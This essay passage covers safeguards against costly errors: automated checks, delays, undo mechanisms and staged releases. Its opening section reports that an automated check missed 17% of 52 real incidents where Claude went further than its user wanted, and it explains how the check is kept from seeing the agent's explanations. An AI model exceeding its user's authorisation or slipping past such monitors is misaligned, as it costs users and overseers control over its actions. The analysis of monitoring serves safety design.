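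The automated check performs worse on harder cases. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real incidents in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, though it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. A quick first filter within the same system missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones.

Suppose 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The filter alone would catch about nine of them and block 849 harmless actions. The full system would catch about eight and block 40 harmless actions. The filter's extra caution would therefore catch about one more dangerous action but cause roughly 800 more false alarms, and people who get that many false alarms tend to switch the check off.

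Anthropic made the automated check more independent by giving it only the user's messages and the commands, not the agent's explanations. Those explanations therefore can't influence whether the check treats a deletion as safe, whereas a nurse can unintentionally persuade a colleague that a dose is right. But the check is meant to judge whether the user authorised an action, so it may approve a mistake that the user clearly requested. A few "hard deny" rules, such as the one against sending secrets outside the company, apply even when the user asks, so they come closer to protecting against the user's own mistakes.

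Better checks don't always slow people down. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the automated check submit about 25% more pull requests, though this may be because keen users adopted it first. But a weakness in a shared check affects every user at once, while inattentive people miss different things.

### Time to stop

A delay gives people a chance to notice an error, if someone checks. US exchanges, for example, pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves too far too quickly. Traders can use the pause to find out whether the price moved because of real news or because someone typed a wrong number. But investors who urgently need to sell can't do so until trading resumes.

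Delays could be particularly useful against loss-chasing, because the temptation is strongest just after a loss. A firm could let traders reduce their positions at any time but make them wait until the next day to raise a loss limit. In the experiments by Heimer and colleagues, people who could abandon their limits mostly did, so the firm would have to enforce the wait. The delay would sometimes stop a trader from making a good bet in time.

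It usually makes sense to slow down starting an action but not stopping it. For instance, two officers might have to agree before sending a missile alert, but either could cancel it. In Hawaii, sending the alert was much quicker than correcting it, and Knight's staff looked for the fault while the orders kept going out. But somebody will occasionally press a stop button for no good reason, and stopping can be dangerous in a power station or an operating theatre.

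A delay may do more harm than the errors it prevents when acting too slowly is the main danger. A hospital can't wait an hour to treat a heart attack. Slowing nuclear retaliation could also weaken deterrence.

### Ways to undo

If people can easily undo an action, they don't need to check it beforehand. Anthropic's automated check skips edits to files inside the user's project, partly because developers can review those changes later in a version control system, which keeps earlier copies. Backups let people restore databases, but only if whatever deletes the data can't delete the backups too. Backups also can't reverse a password leak or a payment to a stranger.

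A staged release makes part of an action reversible by doing it on a small scale first. Suppose a company wants to update 100,000 machines and starts with 1,000. If the update breaks one machine in 50, about 20 will fail, and engineers can stop the update before it breaks about 1,980 more. If it breaks only one in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of the first 1,000 will fail. The full release would then break about ten machines, which is a small loss unless one broken machine can damage the others.

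The seed agency in the previous section could have planted its new wheat on a tenth of the farms. Even if the trial station had mislabelled every record, the agency would have discovered the mistake when rust appeared in those fields, and the other nine tenths would still have had a normal harvest. If the wheat had been as good as the agency believed, most farmers would have lost a year of better crops by waiting.

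A small trial won't reveal harm that appears only at full scale or years later. The trial itself can also grow out of control if it releases something that multiplies, as Thomas Austin's rabbits did when they spread across Australia.

### Matching the safeguard to the error

For reversible errors, the least burdensome approach is usually to let people act, check for errors soon afterwards, and undo them. Safeguards against irreversible errors have to work before the action, so limits on how much one action can affect, independent checks and delays matter most.

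| Action | Can people undo it? | Suitable safeguard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent edits files with saved earlier versions | Yes | Review afterwards | Some rework |
| A bank moves money between its own ledgers | Yes, for a while | Compare balances the same day | Staff time |
| An agent deletes live data | Only with separate backups | No access by default | Slower work |
| A broker sells shares | No | A hard limit on order size | Some large, correct orders have to wait |
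| A president orders a nuclear first strike | No | A second person's consent | A slower decision, and perhaps less credible threats |

Many actions are reversible only for a limited time. A bank can cancel a wrong credit until the customer withdraws the money, and a company can restore a deleted file until it overwrites the backup. A review has to happen before that point, so a weekly check will usually come too late for an error that becomes permanent overnight.

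People can also be wrong about whether they can undo an action. After a GitLab engineer deleted the company's main database in 2017, the company discovered during the recovery that several of its backup methods hadn't been working. Restoring a backup every few months as a test takes an engineer some hours, but a company that skips this test may be treating irreversible actions as reversible.
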